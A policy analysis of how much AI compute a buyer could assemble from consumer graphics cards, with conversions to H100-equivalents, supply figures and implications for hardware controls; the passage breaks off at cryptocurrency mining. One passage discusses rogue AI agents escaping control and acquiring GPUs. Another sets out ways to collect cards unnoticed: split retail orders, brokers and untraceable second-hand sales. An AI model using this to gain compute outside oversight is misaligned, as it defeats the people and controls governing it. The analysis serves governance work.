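# Consumer graphics cards as a source of AI compute: how much can be bought, what it costs, and what it means for hardware controls

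## Why the sale of gaming graphics cards matters for controlling AI hardware

A consumer graphics card is a circuit board that produces the images on a gaming PC's screen. Nvidia sells these cards as GeForce RTX and AMD as Radeon RX, and anyone can buy one in a shop. The card's main chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), can also train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia makes related processors for data centres, including the A100, H100 and B200. The US government controls exports of the most powerful of these data-centre chips but largely exempts gaming cards. Whether controls on AI hardware will work therefore depends partly on how much computing power, or compute, a buyer could assemble from gaming cards.

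Games and AI can use the same chip because they need similar arithmetic. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, and a game must calculate a colour for each of them many times a second. The procedure is much the same for every pixel, and the result for one rarely depends on its neighbour's. Chip designers therefore gave the GPU thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, whereas a PC's central processor has a few cores that can each do more complicated things. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also consists of many small calculations that a chip can do at once. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies its inputs by stored values called weights, then adds up the products.

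Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. A chip that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s for an hour does 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP.

### Training, running and the case of AlexNet

Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs an example through the network to get an answer (the forward pass), compares it with the right answer, and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). It repeats this for millions of examples or more. Running a model, called inference, takes only the forward pass, with the weights fixed.

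By 2012, gaming cards were powerful enough to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained its 60 million weights in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each at launch. Their entry won that year's ImageNet contest. According to Neurohive's *AlexNet*, the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

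The compute used to train AlexNet is easy to reconstruct. One layer connected 4,096 units to another 4,096, giving 16.8 million weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per image. The forward pass through the whole network took about 1.43 × 10^9 FLOP, and a backward pass takes roughly twice that. Training ran for ninety rounds through 1.2 million images, for a total of about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the two cards would have finished in under two days at full speed. They took about three times as long, so their utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real job achieves, was around 30 per cent.

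Training a frontier model now takes far more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-4, about forty million times the AlexNet figure. Training at that scale needs a cluster, which is many servers working together, and fast links between the chips (the interconnect) so that they can keep exchanging intermediate results. Data-centre chips suit this work better than gaming cards because most of them use HBM, which is faster and more expensive than the GDDR memory in gaming cards, and because their makers design them to be linked in large numbers.

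Running a finished model costs much less than training one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, although companies that serve millions of users run so many copies that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, can cost even less. They report that researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Limits on hardware can therefore tightly restrict the training of frontier models while doing almost nothing to restrict the use or alteration of models whose weights are already in circulation.

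### The premise of compute governance

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to compute. The case for it starts from the fact that a chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, while anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute practical to regulate: an authority can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and very few firms supply it.

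By their figures, Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Whoever holds a chip can exclude an unwelcome user by disconnecting them. Chips are also easy to measure, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.

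Larger AI clusters are easier to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts (MW) before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably identify sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is hardware with the same peak 16-bit speed as one H100). A site of that size stands out because it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves far larger buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the coolers look like those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10 MW threshold is only a rough guide to what an intelligence agency could find, because it comes from a single open-source study, whose image classifier detected every facility above that power and missed all four below it.

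Ownership records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is still a great deal of compute, but the figure gives inspectors an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

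The bound covers only the chips that someone has decided to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulation in the European Union and the United States has relied on developers and cloud companies to report their own compute. It adds that export controls assume there is some way to stop a restricted buyer from pooling many weaker chips, but do not provide one.

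### How gaming cards escape the count

Gaming cards are the obvious candidates for such pooling. Their chips are similar to data-centre chips. Nvidia and AMD sell millions of the cards through retailers and PC builders, and no central register records who owns them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of control devices built into AI hardware, describes Nvidia's best gaming GPUs as "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data-centre GPUs and arguably better value.

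The four properties hold unevenly for these cards. Measuring one card is no harder than measuring an H100, but nobody can count how many cards a given person holds. Exclusion is weaker for cards sold at retail, because the buyer takes the hardware home and needs no cloud company's permission to use it. Detection depends on where the owner puts the cards. Thousands of them in one hall produce heat that has to be removed, as in any cluster, while the same cards spread over many small rooms leave little that a satellite could detect.

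Of the features that make AI hardware controllable, concentrated supply applies best to gaming cards. A handful of US companies dominate the market, so a government could still regulate the makers before the cards reach a shop. But some of the other bottlenecks disappear. Koopmanschap and Barten base part of their case for tracking new chips on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three firms produce, and on advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates. GeForce cards use neither, so a rule that tracks those components would miss them.

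Most work on compute governance leaves out gaming cards, usually on purpose. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary people's privacy and burden a large part of the economy for little gain. They concede that someone could in principle link many gaming GPUs into a dedicated cluster, and that the loss of performance might not deter a determined buyer. They also warn that if regulators exclude consumer hardware, more and more capabilities, some of them dangerous, will come within reach of "ungovernable" compute. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer GPUs could be used to break an agreement.

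Aarne and Petrie think the exemption is probably safe, given reasonable efforts to stop any one actor from stockpiling cards. They doubt enough cards exist for a stockpile to matter for frontier AI, and expect a buyer who took a large share to attract attention. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a state or a big company that filled data centres with gaming cards. Distributors could also show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers.

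How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the control. If it is meant to monitor the most capable current models, whose training takes ever more compute, gaming cards that escape it matter little. They matter more if the control is meant to keep a fixed level of capability from certain people or groups, because better algorithms reduce the compute required for that level every year, while the cards already in private hands stay there.

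### Who needs the estimate

An export-control official needs to know how many cards a whole country could gather over several years. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that Chinese actors could probably acquire millions of consumer GPUs this decade, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The study forecast that such a stockpile would be enough to copy GPT-4 quickly but not to reach the frontier, and would provide a fifth or less of the compute from China's own AI chips. These forecasts have aged, since the study predates GPT-5. At the scale of a country, a few thousand cards hardly matter. How much consumer GPUs matter for export controls depends on annual production, the share of it that one country can buy, and whether Chinese firms have something better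 to use.

The drafter of a treaty or registration rule has to set a threshold, the cluster size above which the owner must declare it, and needs to know how many gaming cards fit under it. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or two standard eight-chip servers. Satellites can't detect a cluster that small, so enforcement has to rely on sales and ownership records. Aarne and Petrie think a census of data-centre chips could easily reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most of them and already keep records for export control. They consider it impractical to recall the gaming cards already in circulation. A rule that includes gaming cards is therefore hard to enforce, so a drafter may want to exempt them and would then need to know how much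 compute the exemption leaves uncovered.

A few dozen gaming cards could be enough for a small group, or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, to run one copy of a capable model, and fine-tuning may take fewer. Hardware is therefore seldom the main obstacle at this scale. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors will keep getting small amounts of compute from consumer GPUs, and hope instead to keep the weights of powerful models out of their reach. In a November 2024 post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, saw no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying into the thousands or millions, and thought they would have many ways to obtain GPUs. This judgement about a threat model does not establish how many gaming cards such agents could buy before someone noticed.

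All three can work through the same estimate and stop at the step they need. The first step is to work out how many H100-equivalents one card is worth. The second is to estimate how many cards the market would supply and at what price. The third covers the servers, networking, power and cooling needed to turn the cards into a cluster. The cluster's size and speed then determine what it could train and what it could run. The last step is to check whether export rules, registration thresholds or controls built into chips would stop the buyer.

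A hypothetical buyer who wants 10,000 GeForce RTX 5090 cards illustrates the steps. The RTX 5090 is the top card of the generation Nvidia launched in January 2025. That is hundreds of times as many cards as one copy of an AI model is likely to need, but at most a hundredth of the stockpile that IAPS thought China could build.

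## Measuring one card against a data-centre chip

Converting a gaming card into H100-equivalents takes a single division. The hard part is picking the right two numbers, because chip makers publish many speeds for each product. In Nvidia's architecture paper for the RTX 50 series, those for the RTX 5090 run from about 105 to 3,352 trillion operations a second. The conversion needs the dense 16-bit matrix speed:

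H100-equivalents per card = the card's dense 16-bit matrix speed ÷ the H100's (about 990 TFLOP/s)

One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. On an Nvidia chip, matrix speed is the speed of the tensor cores, which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. "Dense" means that the chip skips none of the multiplications.

The RTX 5090 has a dense 16-bit matrix speed of 209.5 TFLOP/s, so one card equals 0.21 H100-equivalents, and matching one H100 takes 4.7 cards. The card has 680 tensor cores that each do 128 operations per clock tick, at 2.407 billion ticks a second. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, but each does about eight times as many operations per tick.

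Nvidia's H100 product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications, so the formula uses half of it, or about 990. Nvidia (2022), in a technical description written before the chip shipped, gave round estimates of 1,000 without skipping (dense) and 2,000 with it. The 990 figure is for the SXM version, which mounts on a special server board and is the usual yardstick. The H100 NVL, which fits an ordinary expansion slot, reaches about 835, and an RTX 5090 would count as a quarter of an H100 NVL.

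### Specifications of gaming cards and data-centre chips

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Fastest link (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 210 | 0.21 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | 575 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 165 | 0.17 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | 450 |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | 113 | 0.11 | 16 | 960 | 128 | 360 |
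| GeForce RTX 5070 Ti | 88 | 0.09 | 16 | 896 | 128 | 300 |
| Radeon RX 7900 XTX | 123 | 0.12 | 24 | 960 | 64 | 355 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 0.32 | 80 | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| H100 SXM | 990 | 1 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 700 |
| Blackwell (data-centre version) | 2,500 | 2.5 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. The link column gives total traffic in both directions. The gaming cards connect through PCI Express, the standard slot on a PC's motherboard, and the data-centre chips connect through NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips.

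Most of these figures come from the makers' specifications, including Nvidia's paper on the RTX 40 series, which covers the RTX 4090. The Radeon row uses AMD's general 16-bit rating for its card. The A100's bandwidth and power come from a comparison on a personal website, *H100 white paper*. Its link speed is calculated from Nvidia's statement that the H100's 900 GB/s was a 50 per cent increase over the A100.

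The 16-bit speed in the last row is an inference. Nvidia uses the name Blackwell both for the RTX 50 series and for a much larger data-centre chip, sold in products such as the B200. Nvidia's article on the later Blackwell Ultra lists the earlier data-centre chip's dense 8-bit speed as 5,000 TFLOP/s but doesn't include its 16-bit speed. Nvidia's tensor cores run 16-bit arithmetic at half the 8-bit rate, so the table lists 2,500 TFLOP/s.

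### Number formats, sparsity and sums

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the chip can fit more numbers in the same memory and do more operations per second, but it rounds each number more coarsely. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed, and the RTX 50 series can go down to 4 bits. Training has mostly used 16-bit numbers, although the H100 can mix in 8-bit ones. Once trained, a model often works with less precise numbers.

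Sparsity lets Nvidia's tensor cores skip multiplications by zero and run twice as fast, but only if an engineer has pruned the network so that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Ordinary training changes all the weights and gets no benefit, so the dense figure, which leaves out this doubling, is the right one for estimating training compute.

Even careful readers can overlook the precision setting for sums. A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. The inputs may have 16 bits while the total has 32, and training usually requires the 32-bit total because a 16-bit one loses small contributions. If every product in a layer with 4,096 inputs, like the one in AlexNet, were exactly 1, a 16-bit total that adds them one at a time would stop at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and the chip rounds it back down. A 32-bit total would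 reach 4,096.

GeForce cards run at half speed when they keep 32-bit totals instead of 16-bit ones. The RTX 5090 reaches 419 TFLOP/s with 16-bit totals and 209.5 with 32-bit totals, and the RTX 4090 reaches 330 and 165. An H100 does not slow down in this way, so an RTX 5090 is equivalent to 0.42 H100s with 16-bit totals and 0.21 with 32-bit totals. The lower figure is safer for training, particularly because Nvidia lists BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range that many developers prefer for training, only with 32-bit totals. The higher figure can apply to running a finished model.

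Switching to 8-bit numbers changes the ratio little if the totals stay at 32 bits. The RTX 5090 then does 419 TFLOP/s, again about a fifth of the H100's 1,979. Nvidia's papers give different figures for the RTX 4090 in this mode. The paper on the 2022 generation gives 661 TFLOP/s, the same as with 16-bit totals, while the later RTX 50 paper gives 330. The later figure is probably correct, because every other row of the specification shows the rate halving with 32-bit totals.

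### The "AI TOPS" mistake

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, without making any of these distinctions. Dividing that figure by the H100's 990 gives 3.4 H100s per card, or 34,000 H100-equivalents for a cluster of 10,000 cards, which is sixteen times the correct number.

The error comes from four successive doublings. The advertised figure assumes 4-bit numbers and a network pruned for sparsity. Without sparsity, it falls to 1,676. Using 8-bit numbers halves that to 838, and using 16-bit numbers halves it again to 419. Keeping the totals in 32-bit numbers brings it back to 209.5.

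Dividing by the H100's advertised 1,979 TFLOP/s instead removes the sparsity error, since both numbers then assume pruning, but still gives 1.7 H100s per card. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so none of its speeds exactly matches the AI TOPS figure. For a model that runs well on 4-bit numbers, the fairest comparison is with the H100's dense 8-bit speed, and there the RTX 5090 reaches 0.85 of an H100. This 4-bit speed is a real advantage for some inference jobs, provided arithmetic speed is what limits them. Compared with the data-centre Blackwell, which runs 4-bit numbers at 10,000 TFLOP/s, the RTX 5090 is back to a sixth of the speed.

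Nvidia's benchmarks can mix formats in the same way. The RTX 50 paper reports that the image generator FLUX.dev takes 15 seconds to make a picture on an RTX 4090 and just over five on an RTX 5090, but the older card used 16-bit numbers and the newer one 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers on both, the newer card's peak speed is only 27 per cent higher, so most of the threefold gain must come from elsewhere, chiefly the smaller format.

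### Memory, bandwidth and links

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, and an RTX 5090 compares differently with an H100 on other specifications. It has 40% of the H100's memory, 53% of its memory bandwidth and 14% of its link speed, and it draws 82% as much power.

A card's memory limits how much of a model it can hold. The 4.7 gaming cards that match one H100 in arithmetic have about 150 GB in total, compared with the H100's 80 GB. But each card has only 32 GB, so a model that fits on one H100 may have to be split across several cards, which then have to exchange intermediate results.

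The gaming card compares best on memory bandwidth. An H100 must do about 295 operations on each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, while an RTX 5090 needs to do only about 117. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip rereads the model's weights for every word or part of a word and does little arithmetic on each weight. The RTX 5090's performance on this task is therefore closer to half of an H100's than to a fifth, as long as the model fits in the card's memory.

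In large jobs, the biggest handicap of the RTX 40 and 50 series is that they lack NVLink and have only PCI Express. NVLink moves seven times as much data between H100s as the RTX 5090's PCI Express slot can carry, and fourteen times as much between data-centre Blackwell chips. Switches extend NVLink across whole racks, so that 72 Blackwell chips can exchange data at full speed. The gap is smaller relative to arithmetic speed, as a single RTX 5090 has about two-thirds of the link capacity per TFLOP/s that an H100 has. But its traffic shares the server's ordinary connections, and the same job requires synchronising nearly five times as many chips. How much this slows training depends on the method, and measured results are a better guide than the specifications.

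Unlike bandwidth, power use favours the H100. One H100-equivalent made of RTX 5090s draws about 2.7 kW at maximum, nearly four times the H100's 700 W. These figures exclude the servers around the chips.

### Physical limits and limits Nvidia chooses

Some of these differences follow from how the chips are built. Others are product decisions that Nvidia could reverse, so a conversion between gaming cards and data-centre chips may not hold for several years. The clearest evidence is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card that uses the same chip design, GB202, as the RTX 5090. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, an independent analysis, confirms this and reports that the professional card has 188 of the chip's 192 processing blocks switched on, against 170 in the gaming card.

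Nvidia's architecture paper for the professional cards gives the RTX PRO 6000 a dense 16-bit speed of 503.8 TFLOP/s, whether totals are kept in 16 or 32 bits. With 16-bit totals, its extra blocks and faster clock account exactly for its lead over the RTX 5090: 419 × (188 ÷ 170) × (2,617 ÷ 2,407) = 503.8. With 32-bit totals, scaling up the RTX 5090's speed in the same way gives only half the professional card's speed. The silicon can evidently handle 32-bit totals at full speed, and Nvidia has limited the GeForce version to half.

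The same calculation applies to the two previous generations. The RTX 4090 and RTX 3090 run at half rate with 32-bit totals, while the professional cards built on the same chip designs do not. At least one data-centre card also runs at half rate, so a regulator couldn't use the reduced rate to tell gaming cards from data-centre ones. Nvidia rates that card, the L40, which shares its design with the RTX 4090, at 181 TFLOP/s, half the 364 TFLOP/s of the professional RTX 6000 Ada.

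The 4.7-fold gap between an H100 and an RTX 5090 is the product of three factors. A factor of 2 comes from the restriction on 32-bit sums. Another factor of 1.2 comes from Nvidia switching off some blocks and running the card at a lower clock, partly as a product choice and partly so that it can sell large chips with a few faulty blocks. The remaining factor of nearly 2 separates the H100 from the professional card and comes from the physical design of the chips. The two chips are similar in size, at 814 square millimetres for the H100 and 750 for GB202, but the H100 uses far more of its area for matrix arithmetic. Hardly any of the H100 can draw graphics, whereas GB202 needs hardware for tracing light rays and filling in textures.

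Memory size is largely a choice by the manufacturer too. The RTX PRO 6000 carries 96 GB, three times as much as the RTX 5090, although the two cards' memory connections have the same width and speed. Buyers can sometimes change the memory size themselves. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with larger memory chips or rebuild them in a shape that suits servers.

Memory bandwidth is harder to change. GB202 has 512 data lines to its memory, each carrying 28 billion bits a second, which gives the 1,792 GB/s listed in the table for both the gaming and professional cards. The H100's HBM sits beside the processor and connects to it through 5,120 slower lines. No driver or memory upgrade can add those connections to a finished gaming chip. The lack of NVLink looks like the same kind of limit, since the professional card's specification also lists only PCI Express.

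Nvidia also restricts the cards by contract. According to IAPS, the licence for its consumer driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, prohibits use in data centres, which limits access to support and warranty service. The clause does not slow the card. A company that depends on Nvidia for other products has reason to comply with it, but a buyer already hiding from the authorities probably does not. IAPS judges that the driver, shape and support problems are manageable with substantial engineering effort.

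### Is the gap widening?

The gap in peak speed between data-centre chips and gaming cards has widened with each generation. An A100 was 4.4 times as fast as an RTX 3090, an H100 is 6 times as fast as an RTX 4090, and a data-centre Blackwell is about 12 times as fast as an RTX 5090. Aarne and Petrie describe the best gaming GPUs as not dramatically less powerful than the leading data-centre ones, which is defensible if the comparison is with an H100, but much less so if it is with a Blackwell.

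The last jump in the data-centre chip's lead is partly due to packaging. The data-centre Blackwell consists of two large pieces of silicon that work as one chip, and each piece is again about 6 times as fast as an RTX 5090. Packaging doesn't explain the whole jump, because the data-centre chips' lead in performance per watt also grew, from a factor of about 3.8 in both earlier generations to 5.7 in the latest.

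Nvidia's gaming cards are improving more slowly than before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* calculates that the RTX 5090 gained 27 per cent in ordinary 32-bit speed over the RTX 4090, after a gain of 132 per cent in the previous generation. Nvidia used the same manufacturing process for both cards and made the chip 22 per cent larger. The power limit rose by 28 per cent, so the newer card does no more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the older one. Another 27 per cent gain without a better process would require an even larger chip and over 700 W of power, which would be hard to cool inside a gaming PC.

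IAPS expected the gap to grow more slowly. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. These forecasts are of training speed, so they can't be compared directly with ratios of peak speed. As IAPS argues, Nvidia still has a reason to maintain the gap, because it earns more if companies can't substitute cheap gaming cards for data-centre chips. IAPS adds that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only products a US firm could sell into China's AI market.

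H100-equivalents also don't capture some recent improvements in data-centre chips. Blackwell Ultra has the same 8-bit speed as its predecessor and presumably the same 16-bit speed, so both count as 2.5 H100-equivalents. But Blackwell Ultra is 50 per cent faster at 4-bit arithmetic and has 288 GB of memory, up from 192 GB. The gap between consumer cards and data-centre chips can therefore widen for inference while the 16-bit ratio stays the same.

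### The value of 10,000 RTX 5090 cards

At 0.21 H100-equivalents each, the buyer's 10,000 cards provide about 2,100 H100-equivalents. This is the figure to use for estimating training compute or comparing against a legal threshold.

A reasonable range is 1,800 to 4,200. The lower end allows for heat, because Nvidia calculates peak speeds at the boost clock, which a card may not sustain in a hot room full of other cards. At its base clock of 2.01 GHz, the RTX 5090 would be worth 0.18 of an H100 running at peak speed. The upper end assumes either work that needs only 16-bit totals or cards on which someone has lifted Nvidia's restriction. Comparing against the H100 NVL would give 2,500.

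For running models rather than training them, the same cards could be more useful than the range suggests. Together they hold as much memory as 4,000 H100s and can read it as fast as 5,300 H100s can, although no single card holds more than 32 GB. The cards alone would draw up to 5.75 MW, compared with about 1.5 MW for 2,100 H100s.

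## How many cards can be bought, and at what price

Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, according to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. That is the most that gamers, PC builders and AI developers together could buy new in a year, and few of those cards were as fast as the RTX 5090. An estimate for one buyer has to narrow this total to the fast cards, and then to the number of those that a single customer could get.

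### A year's supply

Graphics card shipments stayed high for most of 2026, and about 46.5 million cards shipped in the year to September. Peddie counted 11.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 (*Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*) and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 10 per cent from the first (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Shipments then fell 9.9 per cent to 11.2 million in the third quarter, according to eTeknix (*Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly*).

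Jon Peddie Research's own page reports that shipments rose 10 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) gives 5.9 per cent. Both give 12.5 million cards for that quarter, so the growth rates imply different first-quarter totals, 11.4 million on the firm's figures and 11.8 million on the magazine's. The firm probably revised its earlier number. There is a similar discrepancy in the 2025 total. The four quarters as first published, including the 11.6 million for the second quarter in the firm's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025), add up to about 44.2 million, slightly less than the 44.8 million the firm now uses. Errors of this size hardly matter here, because the other inputs are much less certain.

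The firm's forecasts warrant more caution than its counts. At the end of 2025 Peddie expected the market for PCs and graphics cards to shrink by almost 10 per cent in 2026, yet card shipments in the first three quarters were about 5 per cent higher than a year earlier. Its latest forecast is that shipments will fall to 33.6 million cards in 2028, which would lower the ceiling on purchases by a quarter in three years.

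These counts leave out laptops. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia shipped about 11.25 million graphics chips for desktops in the second quarter of 2026, and another 6.1 million for notebooks and compact PCs. A cluster builder would have to buy a whole computer to get each of those 6.1 million chips.

### How many of the cards are fast?

The firm's public summaries do not break sales down by model, so the share of high-end cards has to come from indirect evidence. One clue is the average price. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, valued the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion for 12.0 million cards, or about $730 each. The cheapest RTX 5090 cost $2,250 around that time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. If all the other cards averaged $450, RTX 5090s would have made up 16 per cent of sales:

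(730 − 450) ÷ (2,250 − 450) = 0.16

The true share must be well below that, because the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti, with list prices of $999 and $749, also raise the average. A second clue is the games shop Steam's monthly survey of players' PCs. In November 2025 the most common RTX 50 card was the mid-range RTX 5070, found in 2.23 per cent of the machines, as Kundu reports in *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share*. The RTX 5090 was therefore in fewer machines. Because the survey covers cards in use rather than cards sold, it can rank the models but not give their shares of a year's sales.

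A share of 5 per cent for the RTX 5090 fits both pieces of evidence, but so would 2 or 8 per cent. The table applies the 5 per cent share, and assumed shares for the next two models, to the 2025 total. It counts every high-end card sold, including AMD's and those left over from the previous generation, as one of these three models.

| Model | Assumed share of sales | Cards a year | H100-equivalents per card | H100-equivalents a year |
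|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 5% | 2.2 million | 0.21 | 0.47 million |
| RTX 5080 | 10% | 4.5 million | 0.11 | 0.51 million |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 15% | 6.7 million | 0.09 | 0.60 million |
| All three | 30% | 13.4 million | | 1.6 million |

The total is not very sensitive to the RTX 5090's share, which is the least certain number. It would be 1.2 million H100-equivalents with a share of 1 per cent and 2.1 million with a share of 10 per cent.

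Dividing annual spending by price gives a rough check that needs no assumption about the mix of cards sold. At list prices, all three models cost between $8,400 and $9,400 per H100-equivalent. If cheaper cards cost about the same for their speed, a market worth $35 billion a year amounts to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents a year. The fast cards would then hold about two-fifths of the compute gamers buy. The rest is in some 30 million slower cards, which would be awkward to assemble into a large system.

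### Gaming cards against the world's AI chips

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, since it describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the total. Stanford University's AI Index gives 17.1 million by early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*.

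The stock's total computing speed in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a stock of 15 to 22 million at the end of 2025 would have reached 24 to 35 million by the middle of 2026.

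A year's supply of fast gaming cards therefore provides about 5 to 7 per cent as much compute as the AI chips already in service. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's Tensor Processing Units in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is more than that year's supply of gaming cards.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, while the ratios for gaming cards here use 16-bit speed. The difference matters little, because with 32-bit accumulation an RTX 5090 is worth about a fifth of an H100 on either measure. Epoch counts only dedicated AI accelerators, so its total doesn't include gaming cards.

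The gaming share looks even smaller for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold over the same year, according to Epoch's index of how many such tasks a chip can serve at once. Chips score higher on the index if they have large, fast memory and quick links to other chips. The index estimates potential rather than measured speed. When Epoch checked it with one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

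### What one buyer could collect

One month's world supply of RTX 5090s would cover an order for 10,000, even if the card makes up only a small share of graphics card sales. If its share is 5 per cent, about 187,000 ship in an average month, and the order would take 5 per cent of them. If its share is 1 per cent, the order would take 27 per cent. The difficulty is for a single buyer to acquire that many.

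Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to firms such as Asus, MSI and Zotac, which build the cards and sell them through distributors to shops and PC builders. When a card is scarce, distributors have to ration it, and they usually serve regular customers first. An unknown company asking for 10,000 cards would have to wait, pay more, or explain why it wanted them. An established PC builder would have less trouble, because it already buys in bulk for an ordinary reason.

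Buying from shops avoids those questions but takes much more labour. Retailers often limit a scarce card to one or two per customer. At one card per order, 20 people each placing five orders a day would need 100 days to buy 10,000 cards, provided the shops stayed in stock and didn't connect the orders. Buying from outside sellers on the big retail sites adds the risk of fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* noted that in September 2026 one of the cheapest RTX 5090s on Amazon came from a shop whose recent reviews included several complaints of undelivered orders.

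Brokers are a third route, and the trade in smuggled data-centre chips in China gives some idea of the quantities they can handle. Epoch AI cites reporting from 2024 in which one vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. At 200 to 300 cards an order, the buyer would need between 33 and 50 orders. Large orders can attract notice. A $120 million purchase in that trade was big enough to prompt an on-site inspection by Nvidia to check that the expensive equipment was properly installed. That reason hardly applies to loose gaming cards, and an RTX 5090 is also much cheaper than the chips those brokers sold.

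Buyers can also get cards second-hand. If RTX 5090s made up 5 per cent of sales from the start of 2025 to September 2026, owners hold about 4 million of them. If one in fifty owners sold each year, 80,000 cards would come onto the market annually. The buyer could also accept older models. About 12,700 used RTX 4090s match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 RTX 5090s, although each has 24 GB of memory instead of 32. Used cards are sold one at a time by thousands of sellers, with unknown wear and often no warranty. Their resale also leaves almost no trace in the makers' sales records, which a regulator would need in order to find them.

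### The precedent of the cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency miners have bought gaming cards in bulk when it was profitable. They run a repetitive calculation that secures a digital currency and receive new coins in return. Gaming cards were well suited to mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, and in 2021 its price was high enough that almost any recent card could mine it at a profit.

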